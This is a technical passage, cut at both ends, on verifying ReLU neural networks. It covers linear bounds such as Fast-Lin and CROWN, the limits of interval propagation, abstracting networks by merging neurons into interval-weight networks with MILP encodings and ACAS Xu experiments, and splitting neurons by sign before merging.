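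In deeper networks, a neuron's weighted sum is not a single linear function of the inputs, so the method uses linear lower and upper bounds on it. These bounds give up to three subproblems: one where the lower bound is at least zero and the neuron is active, one where the upper bound is at most zero and the neuron is inactive, and one in the strip between them, where the neuron's state remains undecided.

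Hjort and Rezine tested their tool, DCut, against ReluVal on the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs. DCut's better cuts meant it needed fewer subproblems in 93.53% of cases. In one case it proved the property with 64 subproblems where ReluVal needed about 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of cases, because it has to solve linear programs for every cut. This result may not hold for networks with more inputs.

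Cutting along every boundary eventually leaves only regions where the network is linear, but there can be exponentially many of them. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, simple enumeration is essentially the best exact method in how its running time scales with the input dimension.

### Linear bounds

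Another remedy is to replace the constant bounds with linear functions of the input. Fast-Lin, the algorithm that Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, introduced, starts from an interval [l, u] for a neuron's weighted sum z. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active and its output is z. If u ≤ 0, its output is zero. If l < 0 < u, Fast-Lin encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines:

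s·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ s·(z − l), where s = u/(u − l)

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at l and u, and the lower line has the same slope but passes through the origin. The steps for the running example on the square from 0 to 4 are as follows.

1. The sum 2x₁ − x₂ lies in [−4, 8], so s = 8/12 = 2/3. The neuron lies between ⅔(2x₁ − x₂) and ⅔(2x₁ − x₂) + 8/3.
2. The sum x₁ − 2x₂ lies in [−8, 4], so s = 4/12 = 1/3. The neuron lies between ⅓(x₁ − 2x₂) and ⅓(x₁ − 2x₂) + 8/3.
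3. The output adds the bounds from step 1 to three times the bounds from step 2.

The result is

7/3·x₁ − 8/3·x₂ ≤ f(x₁, x₂) ≤ 7/3·x₁ − 8/3·x₂ + 32/3

The bounds now vary with the input, but the margin is 32/3, or about 10.7, at every point in the square.

When an output weight is negative, the upper bound on the output uses the neuron's lower line, and the lower bound uses its upper line. In a deeper network, Fast-Lin substitutes these lines into the next layer's weighted sums, which gives linear bounds on those sums in terms of the original inputs. For each neuron in that layer, l is the minimum of the lower bound over the input box, and u is the maximum of the upper bound. Fast-Lin repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the output. Weng and colleagues ran Fast-Lin on networks with up to seven layers and more than 10,000 neurons, and it finished within tens of seconds on one processor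 core.

CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), generalises Fast-Lin by letting each neuron have its own slope for the lower line. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. Tools typically pick 0 or 1 depending on l and u (Baader, Müller and colleagues, *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, 2023). A slope of 1 leaves a triangle of area l²/2 between the line and the ReLU, and a slope of 0 leaves one of area u²/2. Choosing 1 when u is larger than −l, and 0 otherwise, therefore leaves the smaller triangle. In the running example, the first neuron gets slope 1 and the second gets slope 0, so the lower bound becomes 2x₁ − x₂. The upper bound stays the same.

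| Input | f | Interval propagation | Fast-Lin | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 8 | [0, 20] | [4.3, 15] | [5, 15] |
| (2, 1) | 3 | [0, 20] | [2, 12.7] | [3, 12.7] |
| (1, 1) | 1 | [0, 20] | [−0.4, 10.4] | [1, 10.4] |
| (1, 2) | 0 | [0, 20] | [−3, 7.7] | [0, 7.7] |

Both linear methods are much tighter than interval propagation at these four inputs, but interval propagation gives a better lower bound over the whole square. It gives the exact minimum of 0, while the smallest value of Fast-Lin's lower bound is −32/3, at (0, 4), and that of CROWN's is −4. The linear bounds are lower because the sloping lines fall below zero, although the neurons never do. Using slope 0 for both neurons would restore the minimum of 0 but loosen the bound at (3, 1). The running example is a counterexample to the statement in *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (2021) that Fast-Lin's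 output bounds are tighter than those from interval propagation.

Linear bounds are guaranteed only on the box used to compute them. At (10, 0), outside the square, the upper bound from Fast-Lin is 70/3 + 32/3 = 34, but the true output is 50. The chord lies above the ReLU only between l and u, and at (10, 0) both weighted sums exceed their u. The lower bound still holds there because s·z never exceeds ReLU(z), but it could fail in a network with a negative output weight, because the lower bound would then use the chord.

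Applying Fast-Lin to the whole declared domain makes its bounds global, but the margin grows with the domain. For the running example on a square with sides of length s, the margin is 8s/3 at every input. If the inputs went up to 100, the margin would be about 267 even at (1, 2), where the output is zero.

### Networks that are easy to bound

Two networks can compute the same function and still give very different intervals. Consider the ramp that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. It has at least two formulas:

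1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

On [0, 2], interval propagation gives [−1, 2] for the sum and [0, 1] for the nested formula. The nested formula's interval is exact because the outer ReLU cuts off the impossible negative values. Baader and colleagues (2019) give a similar pair of networks with intervals of [0, 3/2] and [0, 1].

This raises the question of whether every function has a network that interval propagation can bound tightly. Baader and colleagues proved that it does. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set Γ of inputs. For every δ > 0, there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B in Γ,

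[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n♯(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ]

Here l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B, and n♯(B) is the result of interval propagation through n. If l + δ > u − δ, the interval on the left is empty.

The proof cuts the graph of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a subnetwork for each slice. The subnetwork outputs 1 where f is well above the slice and 0 where f is well below it. ReLUs clip this output so that the bounds from interval propagation also stay within [0, 1]. For any input box, only slices near the minimum or maximum of f over that box can add error. At most two slices do so at each end of the output interval, so the error at each end is at most δ.

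The interval n♯(B) is sound for n but not necessarily for f. Baader and colleagues illustrate the construction with f(x) = 3x − x³ and δ = 8/5. On [−1, 1] their network gives [−2, 6/5], but f reaches 2. Widening the interval by δ at each end makes it sound for f, because n never differs from f by more than δ.

Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extended the theorem from ReLUs to activation functions they call squashable in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*. An activation function is squashable if it rises from one finite limit to another without ever decreasing, or if copies of it can be combined into a function that does. The sigmoid is already such a function, and ReLUs can be combined into one, ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1. They prove that for any continuous f on a closed and bounded domain, any squashable activation function and any δ > 0, there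 is a network using only that activation function that satisfies the same inequality on every box.

### Why a given network can still be hard to bound

These theorems guarantee that some network with tight intervals exists, but they do not tighten the intervals of an already trained network. Since a trained network is a continuous function, applying one of the theorems to it would give a second network that behaves almost identically and is easy to bound. However, the known constructions place a grid over the input domain, so their size grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

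Wang and colleagues prove that no efficient construction exists, under the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solutions. They consider a network f from [0, 1]ᵐ to [0, 1] and ask for an interval [a, b] that approximates its range to within δ, in the sense of the inequality above. Their theorem has two cases:

- If δ ≥ 1/2, the problem is trivial, because a = b = 1/2 is always an acceptable answer.
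- If δ < 1/2, the problem is both NP-hard and coNP-hard. If the network also runs in polynomial time and its inputs have finite precision, the problem is what they call Δ₂-intermediate: at least as hard as everything in NP and coNP, but still within Δ₂, a class just above both.

Like the proof by Katz and colleagues, the NP-hardness proof encodes a logical formula as a network. Here the network's maximum is above 1/2 + δ if some assignment satisfies the formula and at most 1/2 − δ if none does, so even an approximate maximum is enough to determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

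Suppose a fast algorithm could turn any network into an equivalent one with tight intervals. We could run it on the network that encodes the formula, push the box [0, 1]ᵐ through the result, and read off the approximate maximum, which would solve an NP-hard problem quickly. So having a good network to start with does not, in general, make it easy to find an equivalent one with tight intervals.

### What interval propagation can never do

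For some functions, no network can eliminate the error δ that the universal theorem allows. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, attribute this to functions that take the same value at different inputs. Let f be a ReLU network, y a possible output, and N a nonempty, closed and bounded set of inputs that all produce y. They prove that the relative interior of the smallest box around N contains a box M for which interval propagation gives a set containing y. In one dimension, this means that M lies strictly between the smallest and largest points of N, unless N is a single point.

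For example, the absolute value function equals 1 at both −1 and 1. So for any ReLU network that computes |x|, there is an interval strictly inside (−1, 1) on which interval propagation gives output bounds that include 1. The true maximum on that interval is below 1, so the bounds are not exact.

Mirman and colleagues derive an impossibility result for classifying just three points: −2 and 2, which are labelled negative, and 0, which is labelled positive. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a perfectly robust classifier would give the correct sign for all inputs within any distance ε < 1 of each point. For any ReLU network, interval propagation fails to prove this for at least one such ε. A network that classified all these inputs correctly would have to change sign at −1 and 1, so its output would be zero at both. By the theorem, the output bounds computed by interval propagation would then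 include zero for some input interval strictly between −1 and 1, where the output must be positive.

The function 1 − |x| classifies the three points perfectly. If |x| is computed with the two-neuron network, interval analysis bounds the output on [−ε, ε] by [1 − 2ε, 1], which proves the sign only for ε < 1/2. The universal theorem implies that for any fixed ε < 1, the sign can be proved with some other network, but the impossibility result implies that no single network works for every ε < 1.

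Mirman and colleagues present their result as an explanation for the poor accuracy of provably robust image classifiers. The three-point result alone seems too weak to explain this, because it concerns only distances approaching the halfway point between classes, while practical tests use a much smaller, fixed distance.

Their theorem for networks with one hidden layer is stronger. It applies to networks that exactly reproduce alternating labels of −1 and 1 at the points 2, 4, 6 and so on. For any α between 0 and 1, if there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, interval propagation cannot prove the correct sign within α of every point for any such network. For α = 1/2, nine points are enough. The network needs additional neurons to reverse the slope of its output at each turn, and a neuron that switches on at some point stays on for all larger inputs. For large inputs, the slopes of these neurons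 largely cancel in the output, but interval propagation adds the widths of their intervals. Deeper networks can avoid this by clipping, as the nested ramp formula does.

Baader and colleagues (2023) asked which functions have a network whose computed bounds are exact on every input box. For piecewise linear functions of one variable, interval propagation can be exact if the function is monotone. CROWN-type linear bounds can also be exact for convex functions such as |x|. With several inputs, even the tightest method that treats each ReLU separately fails for some simple functions, such as max(x, y). It fails even though the exact range of max(x, y) on a box is easy to find by hand, because the maximum is at the corner where both inputs are largest and the minimum is at the corner where both are smallest.

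All these limits assume exact real numbers. In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved that the limits disappear in floating-point arithmetic, where there are only finitely many inputs. For any target function rounded to floating-point values, and for most activation functions in use, there is a floating-point network whose intervals match the function's exact minimum and maximum on every box in [−1, 1]ᵈ. Again, the theorem only shows that such a network exists and does not make a given network easier to bound.

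In practice, people try to get easily bounded networks by penalising wide intervals during training. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* notes that the best methods of this kind all build on interval propagation, even though it severely reduces accuracy. Hwang and colleagues report that the best provably robust networks reach less than 63% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, while ordinary networks exceed 99%. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) found that this training works best with wide networks of moderate depth.

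Training a network to resist attacks does not necessarily narrow its intervals. Szász and Bánhelyi compared two networks with six layers of 500 neurons, one trained normally and one trained on inputs altered to fool it. The attack-trained network had narrower symbolic bounds (0.02 against 0.08) but wider plain intervals (96 against 35). Interval-based training targets the plain intervals, but only on small boxes around the training examples, and it produces a new network instead of bounding one already in use.

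## Merging neurons into a network with interval weights

Interval propagation keeps every neuron of the original network and attaches an interval to each neuron's value. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal attach intervals to the weights instead, which lets them replace several neurons with one. The result, an interval neural network, has layers and ReLUs like an ordinary network, but each weight and bias is an interval.

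A network with interval weights maps each input to the set of all outputs we can get by picking one number from each interval and computing the output as usual. An ordinary network is the special case in which every interval contains a single number.

### Building the smaller network

The construction starts from a partition of each hidden layer into groups, and each group becomes one abstract neuron. Input and output neurons are not merged, so the abstract network takes the same inputs and has the same number of outputs as the original. Its weights and biases are computed in four steps.

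1. For two groups in neighbouring layers, collect the weights of all connections from the source group to the target group.
2. Take the hull of these weights, which is the smallest interval that contains them all.
3. Multiply both ends of the hull by the number of neurons in the source group.
4. For each target group, take the hull of its neurons' biases, without multiplying.

In Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's example, two neurons feed two others through weights of 7, 10, 8 and 11. The hull of these weights is [7, 11]. It is multiplied by two because the source group has two neurons, so the merged connection has the weight [14, 22].

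Without the multiplication in step 3, the construction is unsound. Consider a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output, in which every weight is 1. For the input 1, both hidden neurons have the value 1 and the output is 2. If we merge the hidden neurons and use the plain hull, both remaining connections have weight 1, and the only possible output is 1, because the merged neuron contributes only as much as one of the two neurons it replaced. Multiplying its outgoing weight by 2 restores the correct output. Biases need no such factor because each target neuron adds its bias only once.

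### Why one average value can replace a group

The soundness proof shows that, for every input, some choice of weights from the intervals gives exactly the original network's output. With these weights, each merged neuron's value is the average of the values of the neurons it replaces.

Suppose a group of n neurons has values v₁, …, vₙ and connects to a neuron in the next layer through weights w₁, …, wₙ. The group contributes w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ to that neuron's weighted sum. The merged neuron has the average value (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n, so it makes the same contribution if its weight is

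w = n · (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) / (v₁ + … + vₙ)

The fraction is an average of the original weights, with each weight counted in proportion to its neuron's value. If no value is negative, this average lies between the smallest and the largest weight. So w lies between n times the smallest weight and n times the largest, which is the interval from step 3. If all the values are zero, the fraction is undefined, but then the contribution is zero and any weight works.

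The merged neuron must also be able to output the average of the original neurons' ReLU outputs. This average lies between the smallest and the largest output. Since the ReLU is continuous, it maps some number z between the neurons' smallest and largest weighted sums to exactly this average. This z is a mixture of those two sums, for instance three quarters of one and a quarter of the other. The same mixture of the two neurons' incoming weights and biases lies in the hulls and produces z.

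In a deep network, the argument applies layer by layer, and each layer passes averages to the next. Each input and output neuron is alone in its group, so its average is its actual value. The abstract network can therefore always produce the original output.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal state the averaging step for all real numbers, but their proof works only if the values are non-negative. Suppose two neurons have values of 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1 and 0. Their contribution is 1, but their average is 0, and no weight multiplied by 0 gives 1. The step can also fail when the average is nonzero. With values of 3 and −1 and the same weights, the contribution is 3 and the average is 1, so the merged connection would need a weight of 3, but its interval is [0, 2].

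ReLU outputs are never negative, so the theorem holds for the networks that Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal consider. Negative network inputs don't affect the averaging step, because the construction never merges input neurons.

### The running example with both neurons merged

The running example, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + 3·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), has two hidden neurons, so the only possible merge combines them. Their weights from x₁ are 2 and 1, which gives the interval [1, 2]. Their weights from x₂ are −1 and −2, which gives [−2, −1]. Their outgoing weights are 1 and 3, and doubling the hull [1, 3] gives [2, 6].

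The input (3, 1) illustrates the proof. The hidden values there are 5 and 1, and their average is 3. Averaging the incoming weights (2, −1) and (1, −2) gives (1.5, −1.5), which produces the same value, 1.5·3 − 1.5·1 = 3. An outgoing weight of 8/3, which is in [2, 6], then gives the correct output of 8. At (1, 1) the second neuron is inactive, so the hidden values are 1 and 0, and their average is 0.5. Three quarters of (2, −1) plus a quarter of (1, −2) is (1.75, −1.25), which also gives 0.5, and an outgoing weight of 2 gives the correct output of 1.

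To find the bounds, we choose the weights that make the output as small or as large as possible. Both inputs are non-negative, so the merged neuron lies between ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) and ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). The interval abstraction is therefore

g(x₁, x₂) = [2·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), 6·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)]

The bound holds on the whole quadrant because no step of the construction uses an upper limit on the inputs. However, it is loose. At (3, 1) it gives [2, 30], while the true output is 8. The upper end multiplies the larger hidden value, 5, by the larger outgoing weight, 3, and counts the product twice, although the neuron with the value 5 has an outgoing weight of 1 in the original network.

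The result also depends on how we write the network. A positive factor can move through a ReLU, so 3·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) equals ReLU(3x₁ − 6x₂). If we write the second neuron this way, f is unchanged but both outgoing weights are 1. The merged neuron then has incoming weights of [2, 3] and [−6, −1] and an outgoing weight of exactly 2, which gives

g(x₁, x₂) = [2·ReLU(2x₁ − 6x₂), 2·ReLU(3x₁ − x₂)]

| Input | f | Merged as first written | Merged after rescaling | Crude bound [0, 5x₁] |
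|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 8 | [2, 30] | [0, 16] | [0, 15] |
| (2, 1) | 3 | [0, 18] | [0, 10] | [0, 10] |
| (1, 1) | 1 | [0, 6] | [0, 4] | [0, 5] |
| (1, 2) | 0 | [0, 0] | [0, 2] | [0, 5] |

Rescaling almost halves the upper bound at (3, 1), but the result at (1, 2) is no longer exact. Neither version is clearly better than the crude bound, which has no ReLUs. Merging doesn't save any work on such a small network, because computing both ends of the interval takes two ReLUs, as many as the original has. It does save work with larger groups, since fifty merged neurons would also need only two ReLUs.

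### Computing output ranges without products of variables

To bound the outputs over a set of inputs, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal turn the interval network into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. MILPs are NP-hard in general, but commercial solvers such as Gurobi can solve many of them.

The encoding uses non-negativity again to keep the program linear when weights are intervals. If the weights were variables, the constraints would contain their products with the neuron values. When all incoming values are non-negative, however, a weighted sum is smallest with every weight at its lower end and largest with every weight at its upper end, and it can take any value in between. The program therefore needs only these two sums, in which the weights are constants.

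For a neuron with value y and incoming values xₛ, the constraints are

Σ lowerₛ·xₛ + lower bias ≤ y

0 ≤ y

y ≤ Σ upperₛ·xₛ + upper bias + M·q

y ≤ M·(1 − q)

The variable q is either 0 or 1, and M is a constant at least as large as the absolute value of any possible weighted sum. If q = 0, the neuron is active and y lies between the two sums. If q = 1, the last constraint forces y to zero, and the added M ensures that the third constraint holds. The first constraint then requires the smallest possible sum to be zero or less, so the solver can set y to zero only if some choice of weights makes the neuron inactive.

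With the original weights, the merged running example has one hidden value h and the constraints

x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ h, 0 ≤ h, h ≤ 2x₁ − x₂ + M·q, h ≤ M·(1 − q), 2h ≤ y ≤ 6h

On the square where both inputs run from 0 to 3, M = 6 is large enough. Maximising y gives 36, at (3, 0), and minimising it gives 0, so the computed range is [0, 36]. The true range is [0, 15]. The program needs one whole-number variable instead of the two needed for the original network, so the solver has fewer cases to search.

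Because M must be finite, the inputs have to be bounded for each question, although the interval network itself is still global.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal prove that the constraints allow exactly the values the interval network can produce, so all the looseness comes from the merging. The program has a single variable for each merged neuron, so every neuron in the next layer receives the same value from it. Interval propagation through the same weights is faster, but it lets those values differ, as it does with the two copies of x in x − x.

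Their theorem needs a condition on the signs of the inputs but doesn't include one. Suppose an input of −1 reaches a neuron through a weight of [−2, −1]. The product lies between 1 and 2, but the constraints multiply the lower end of the weight by −1 to get a lower bound of 2, and the upper end to get an upper bound of 1. No value satisfies both, and setting q = 1 doesn't help because y would have to be zero, so the solver would report that the network has no output.

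Manino and colleagues note that the method cannot handle negative inputs, so they add their extra input layer before applying it. *Abstraction-based Safety Analysis of Linear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Lal and Prabhakar, 2023) instead divides the input set into regions where no input changes sign, then swaps the two ends of each interval weight on a negative input. With d inputs there can be 2ᵈ regions, which is at most 32 for an ACAS Xu network but far too many for an image.

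The encoding is also useful for networks whose neurons have not been merged. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, keep all the neurons and replace each weight or bias w with the interval [w − δ, w + δ]. This interval network covers every retrained version of the original in which no parameter has changed by more than δ. Their output layer has no ReLU, so each output needs only two constraints, one for the lower sum and one for the upper sum.

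### The ACAS Xu experiment

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tested the method on the ACAS Xu networks and reported detailed results for one of them. They reduced each hidden layer to 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 abstract neurons. For each size, they drew 30 random partitions, built the interval network and ran Gurobi to compute the output range.

Gurobi returned a result only when neurons were merged. Even then, solving the MILP took most of the total time, and that time rose sharply once the abstract network exceeded a certain size. As the abstract network grew, the average upper bound fell steeply at first and then more slowly.

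The upper bound depended on how the neurons were partitioned as well as on the number of abstract neurons per layer. With only two abstract neurons per layer, the largest upper bound among the 30 random partitions was about twice the smallest. The lower bound was 0 in every run, which is uninformative because the paper's definition also applies a ReLU to the output layer, so no output can be negative.

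The experiment shows that merging can make an unsolvable range problem solvable, but it does not show that the resulting ranges are tight enough to prove anything useful. A conference reviewer objected that Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's paper tested one rather small network and compared the method with no other. Manino and colleagues later compared it with other methods and measured extremely large margins.

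A rough calculation shows how the bounds can become so large. Suppose we merge each of the six layers of 50 neurons into a single neuron, and the largest weight between any two layers is 1. The upper end of every merged connection is then 50. If an input gives the first merged neuron an upper bound of 1, the output's upper bound is 50⁶, or about 16 billion. This calculation applies the largest weight to all 50 values in a layer, although many of the original weights are smaller or negative.

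Smaller groups give tighter limits because each group has its own largest weight. Lal and Prabhakar merged the neurons of four ACAS Xu networks eight, four or two at a time. With groups of eight, the computed upper limit on the score for "clear of conflict" was between 1.5 × 10¹⁴ and 3.0 × 10¹⁵. With pairs, it was between 3.9 × 10¹⁰ and 3.3 × 10¹¹, and the computation still took less than six seconds. Only pairs gave limits low enough to prove that the score stays below 10¹², which was their goal.

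However, their way of computing these ranges is unsound. They replace the interval network with two ordinary networks, one with every weight at its lower end and one with every weight at its upper end, and assume that all outputs lie between the outputs of these two. This assumption fails when a later weight is negative. Suppose that for some input two hidden neurons each range from 1 to 2, and the output subtracts the first from the second. Both ordinary networks return 0, since 1 − 1 = 2 − 2 = 0, but the interval network can return anything from −1 to 1.

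Their results on a second benchmark show the problem. A network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons controls a mechanical system made of a cart and a rotor. After two control steps with the original network, one of the system's variables lies between 2.64 and 2.84. The abstraction with seven neurons per layer gives a range that starts at 6.0, so it excludes every value that actually occurs. The ACAS Xu limits are therefore not guaranteed to bound those networks' outputs either.

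### Which neurons to merge

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal leave the choice of partition open. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) describes a case in which merging causes no loss. The neurons in each group must have the same bias and activation function, and must receive the same total weight from each group in the previous layer. They then always have the same value, so a single neuron with ordinary weights can replace them. Prabhakar proves that every network has a smallest equivalent network that such merging can produce, and gives an algorithm that finds it.

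In one of Prabhakar's examples, two neurons that always have equal values feed two others. One target receives them through weights of 1 and 3, and the other through weights of 2 and 2. Each pair adds up to 4, so a single connection with a weight of 4 is exact. The interval construction would give [2, 6], because it uses the individual weights, not their totals. It can introduce a margin even where an exact merge exists.

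Exact merges are rare in practice. Every input neuron is its own group, so two neurons in the first hidden layer can be merged exactly only if all their incoming weights are identical. The two neurons of the running example don't meet this condition, and Prabhakar acknowledges that for many networks the reduction is small. A relaxed version allows the biases and total weights within a group to differ by up to δ. It gives a smaller ordinary network and a bound on how much its outputs can differ from the original's. As with the approximations of Schwartz and colleagues, widening the outputs by this bound would give an interval abstraction.

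If no exact merge exists, it makes sense to start by merging neurons with similar weights, then undo merges where the result is too loose. The original construction complicates this because, when neurons are merged in stages, the intervals depend on the order. Suppose three neurons have outgoing weights of 1, 1 and 3 to the same target.

- Merging all three at once gives 3·[1, 3] = [3, 9].
- Merging the two neurons with weight 1 gives [2, 2], and merging the result with the third gives 2·[2, 3] = [4, 6].
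- Merging a neuron with weight 1 and the neuron with weight 3 gives [2, 6], and merging the result with the remaining neuron gives 2·[1, 6] = [2, 12].

All three intervals are sound, but a refinement procedure would have to keep track of the order. Lal and Prabhakar avoid this by storing the plain hull on each connection and the number of merged neurons on each abstract neuron, and multiplying the two only when they evaluate the network. Every order then gives the hull [1, 3] and the number 3, which is equivalent to [3, 9], but the narrower interval [4, 6] is lost.

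Elboher and colleagues change the merging rule itself, by splitting neurons according to the signs of their weights before merging them.

### Weight sets other than intervals

Separate intervals for each weight cannot express how weights depend on one another. Sotoudeh and Thakur generalise the construction to an abstract neural network, which replaces each layer's weight matrix with a set of matrices. The set can have any suitable shape. A box gives an interval neural network, an octagon limits sums and differences of pairs of weights, and a polyhedron allows any linear constraints. As before, the output for a given input is the set of all results obtained by choosing one matrix from each layer's set.

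Their main example has one input x, two hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and three outputs:

y₁ = h₁ + h₂, y₂ = h₁, y₃ = h₂

Merging the hidden neurons gives an incoming weight between −1 and 1. Doubling the outgoing weights, (1, 1, 0) for h₁ and (1, 0, 1) for h₂, gives (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 2). The box around these two vectors allows any (2, a, b) with a and b between 0 and 2. An octagon can add the constraint a + b = 2, which excludes vectors such as (2, 2, 2).

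This extra constraint preserves the original network's relation y₁ = y₂ + y₃. It doesn't narrow the interval for any single output, so at x = 1 all three still range over [0, 2]. It helps when a later layer combines the outputs. If the next neuron computes y₁ − y₂ − y₃, which is always zero, the box gives a range of [−2, 2] and the octagon gives exactly zero.

A sound weight set must include every weighted average of the merged neurons' weights, and there are infinitely many. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that for convex shapes (those that contain the straight line between any two of their points) it is enough to include the cases where one neuron represents its whole group. Boxes, octagons and polyhedra are convex. If we instead used only the two incoming weights −1 and 1 in the example, the merged neuron at x = 1 would have the value 0 or 1. The first output would then be 0 or 2, which misses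 the true value of 1.

The number of cases is finite but can be huge. If two layers each have 50 neurons merged in pairs, there are 2²⁵ ways to choose representatives in each layer, so there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. For boxes, we can skip this enumeration and take the smallest and largest weight for each pair of groups. Octagons and polyhedra would need a more efficient method at this size. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave the effect of their abstractions on verification times to future work.

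### Which activation functions allow merging

Sotoudeh and Thakur also ask which activation functions can replace the ReLU. They prove that the construction is sound if every activation function σ meets two conditions:

- **Non-negative outputs:** σ(z) ≥ 0 for every z.
- **Weakened intermediate value property:** for any numbers a₁ ≤ … ≤ aₙ, some b between a₁ and aₙ satisfies σ(b) = (σ(a₁) + … + σ(aₙ))/n.

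In the averaging proof, non-negative outputs ensure that a weight from the interval can reproduce the group's contribution, and the intermediate value property ensures that the merged neuron can take the average value. The ReLU and the sigmoid meet both conditions because they are non-negative and continuous, and every continuous function has the intermediate value property.

A threshold function that returns z for z ≥ 1 and 0 otherwise lacks the property, because it never returns a value strictly between 0 and 1. With this function in the example network, the original output at x = 1 is (1, 1, 0). The merged neuron can only be 0 or 1, so the first output of the merged network is 0 or 2. Sotoudeh and Thakur fix this by letting the function return any value between 0 and 1 at the jump.

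Matching theorems show that the conditions are close to necessary. If an activation function lacks the intermediate value property, or returns both positive and negative values, the construction fails for some network and partition. This holds for boxes and for every more precise kind of weight set. The averaging formula also works for functions that return only zero or negative values, because the minus signs cancel.

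Leaky ReLU, a common activation function with outputs of both signs, returns z when z is positive and a fraction of z, here 0.5z, when z is negative. In the example network at x = 1, the hidden values become 1 and −0.5, so the true output is (0.5, 1, −0.5). The merged network multiplies a single hidden value by weights from [2, 2], [0, 2] and [0, 2]. None of these weights is negative, so the second and third outputs cannot have opposite signs, and the merged network cannot produce the true output. This contradicts Lal and Prabhakar's later claim that their version is sound for any continuous activation function.

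Sotoudeh and Thakur fix the construction by shifting the hidden values. If the activation function σ never returns less than −c on the inputs of interest, they replace σ(z) with max(σ(z) + c, 0) and subtract c in the next layer. The new hidden values are never negative, and the network's output doesn't change on those inputs.

Tanh outputs always exceed −1, so c = 1 works for every input and the abstraction remains global. Leaky ReLU outputs have no lower limit, so c depends on the chosen region. In the example, c = 0.5 is enough for x between −1 and 1, but at x = 2 the shifted network returns (1.5, 2, −0.5) while the original returns (1, 2, −1). An abstraction of the shifted network is therefore not guaranteed to bound the original's outputs for x outside [−1, 1]. This repair cannot give a global abstraction of a Leaky ReLU network with unbounded inputs.

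The restriction doesn't apply if we only need a separate interval for each output and compute it by interval propagation. We then give each merged neuron an interval containing the values of all the neurons it replaces. Each product wᵢvᵢ lies in the product of the weight hull and this interval, whatever the signs, so the sum of n such terms lies in n times that product. At x = 1 the merged Leaky ReLU neuron lies in [−0.5, 1], and all three outputs lie in [−1, 2], which contains the true values 0.5, 1 and −0.5. The argument uses no averages or shift, so the bounds hold for every input.

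A solver that gives each merged neuron a single shared value needs the shift. Suppose later layers compute the smaller of y₂ and −y₃. In the original network this minimum is 0.5 at x = 1, but in the merged network it is never positive, because y₂ and y₃ never have opposite signs. The solver would return an upper bound of 0, which excludes the true output. Interval propagation avoids this error because it bounds y₂ and y₃ separately.

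## Splitting neurons by sign before merging them

Only tools that accept interval weights can analyse an interval neural network. In their 2019 framework, Elboher and colleagues instead build an abstract network N̄ with ordinary weights, so any verifier for ReLU networks can analyse it. Its output is never below the output of the original network N:

N̄(x) ≥ N(x) for every input x

The method assumes that the network has one output and that the property has the form "the output never exceeds a limit c". Many other properties can be written this way by adding a few neurons. Suppose a network returns three scores, and the second should never exceed either of the others. We can add the output ReLU(y₂ − y₁) + ReLU(y₂ − y₃), which is positive exactly when the second score exceeds at least one of the others, and set c = 0. The abstract network then bounds this new output rather than the three scores,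 so a question about other scores requires a new abstraction.

### Two splits and four classes

Merging neurons changes their values, so the method has to account for how each change affects the network's output. A neuron is raising if increasing its value never lowers the output, and lowering if increasing it never raises the output. Most neurons in a trained network are neither, because increasing their value raises the output along some paths and lowers it along others. Elboher and colleagues separate these effects by copying neurons.

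The method first replaces each hidden neuron with two copies that have the same incoming weights, and therefore the same value. One copy keeps the positive outgoing weights and the other keeps the negative ones. The method then works backwards from the output, which is labelled raising, and labels each neuron as raising or lowering. Once every neuron in a layer has a label, the method splits each copy in the layer before it again, so that one part connects only to raising neurons and the other only to lowering neurons, which gives four classes.

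| Outgoing weights | Connects to | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Raising neurons | Raising |
| Positive | Lowering neurons | Lowering |
| Negative | Lowering neurons | Raising |
| Negative | Raising neurons | Lowering |

Each original connection belongs to exactly one copy, so the network's output doesn't change. The number of hidden neurons grows at most fourfold, from 300 to at most 1,200 in an ACAS Xu network.

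For example, suppose a neuron feeds two raising neurons with weights 2 and −1, and a lowering neuron with weight 4. It becomes three copies, one for each weight. The copy with weight 2 is raising and the other two are lowering.

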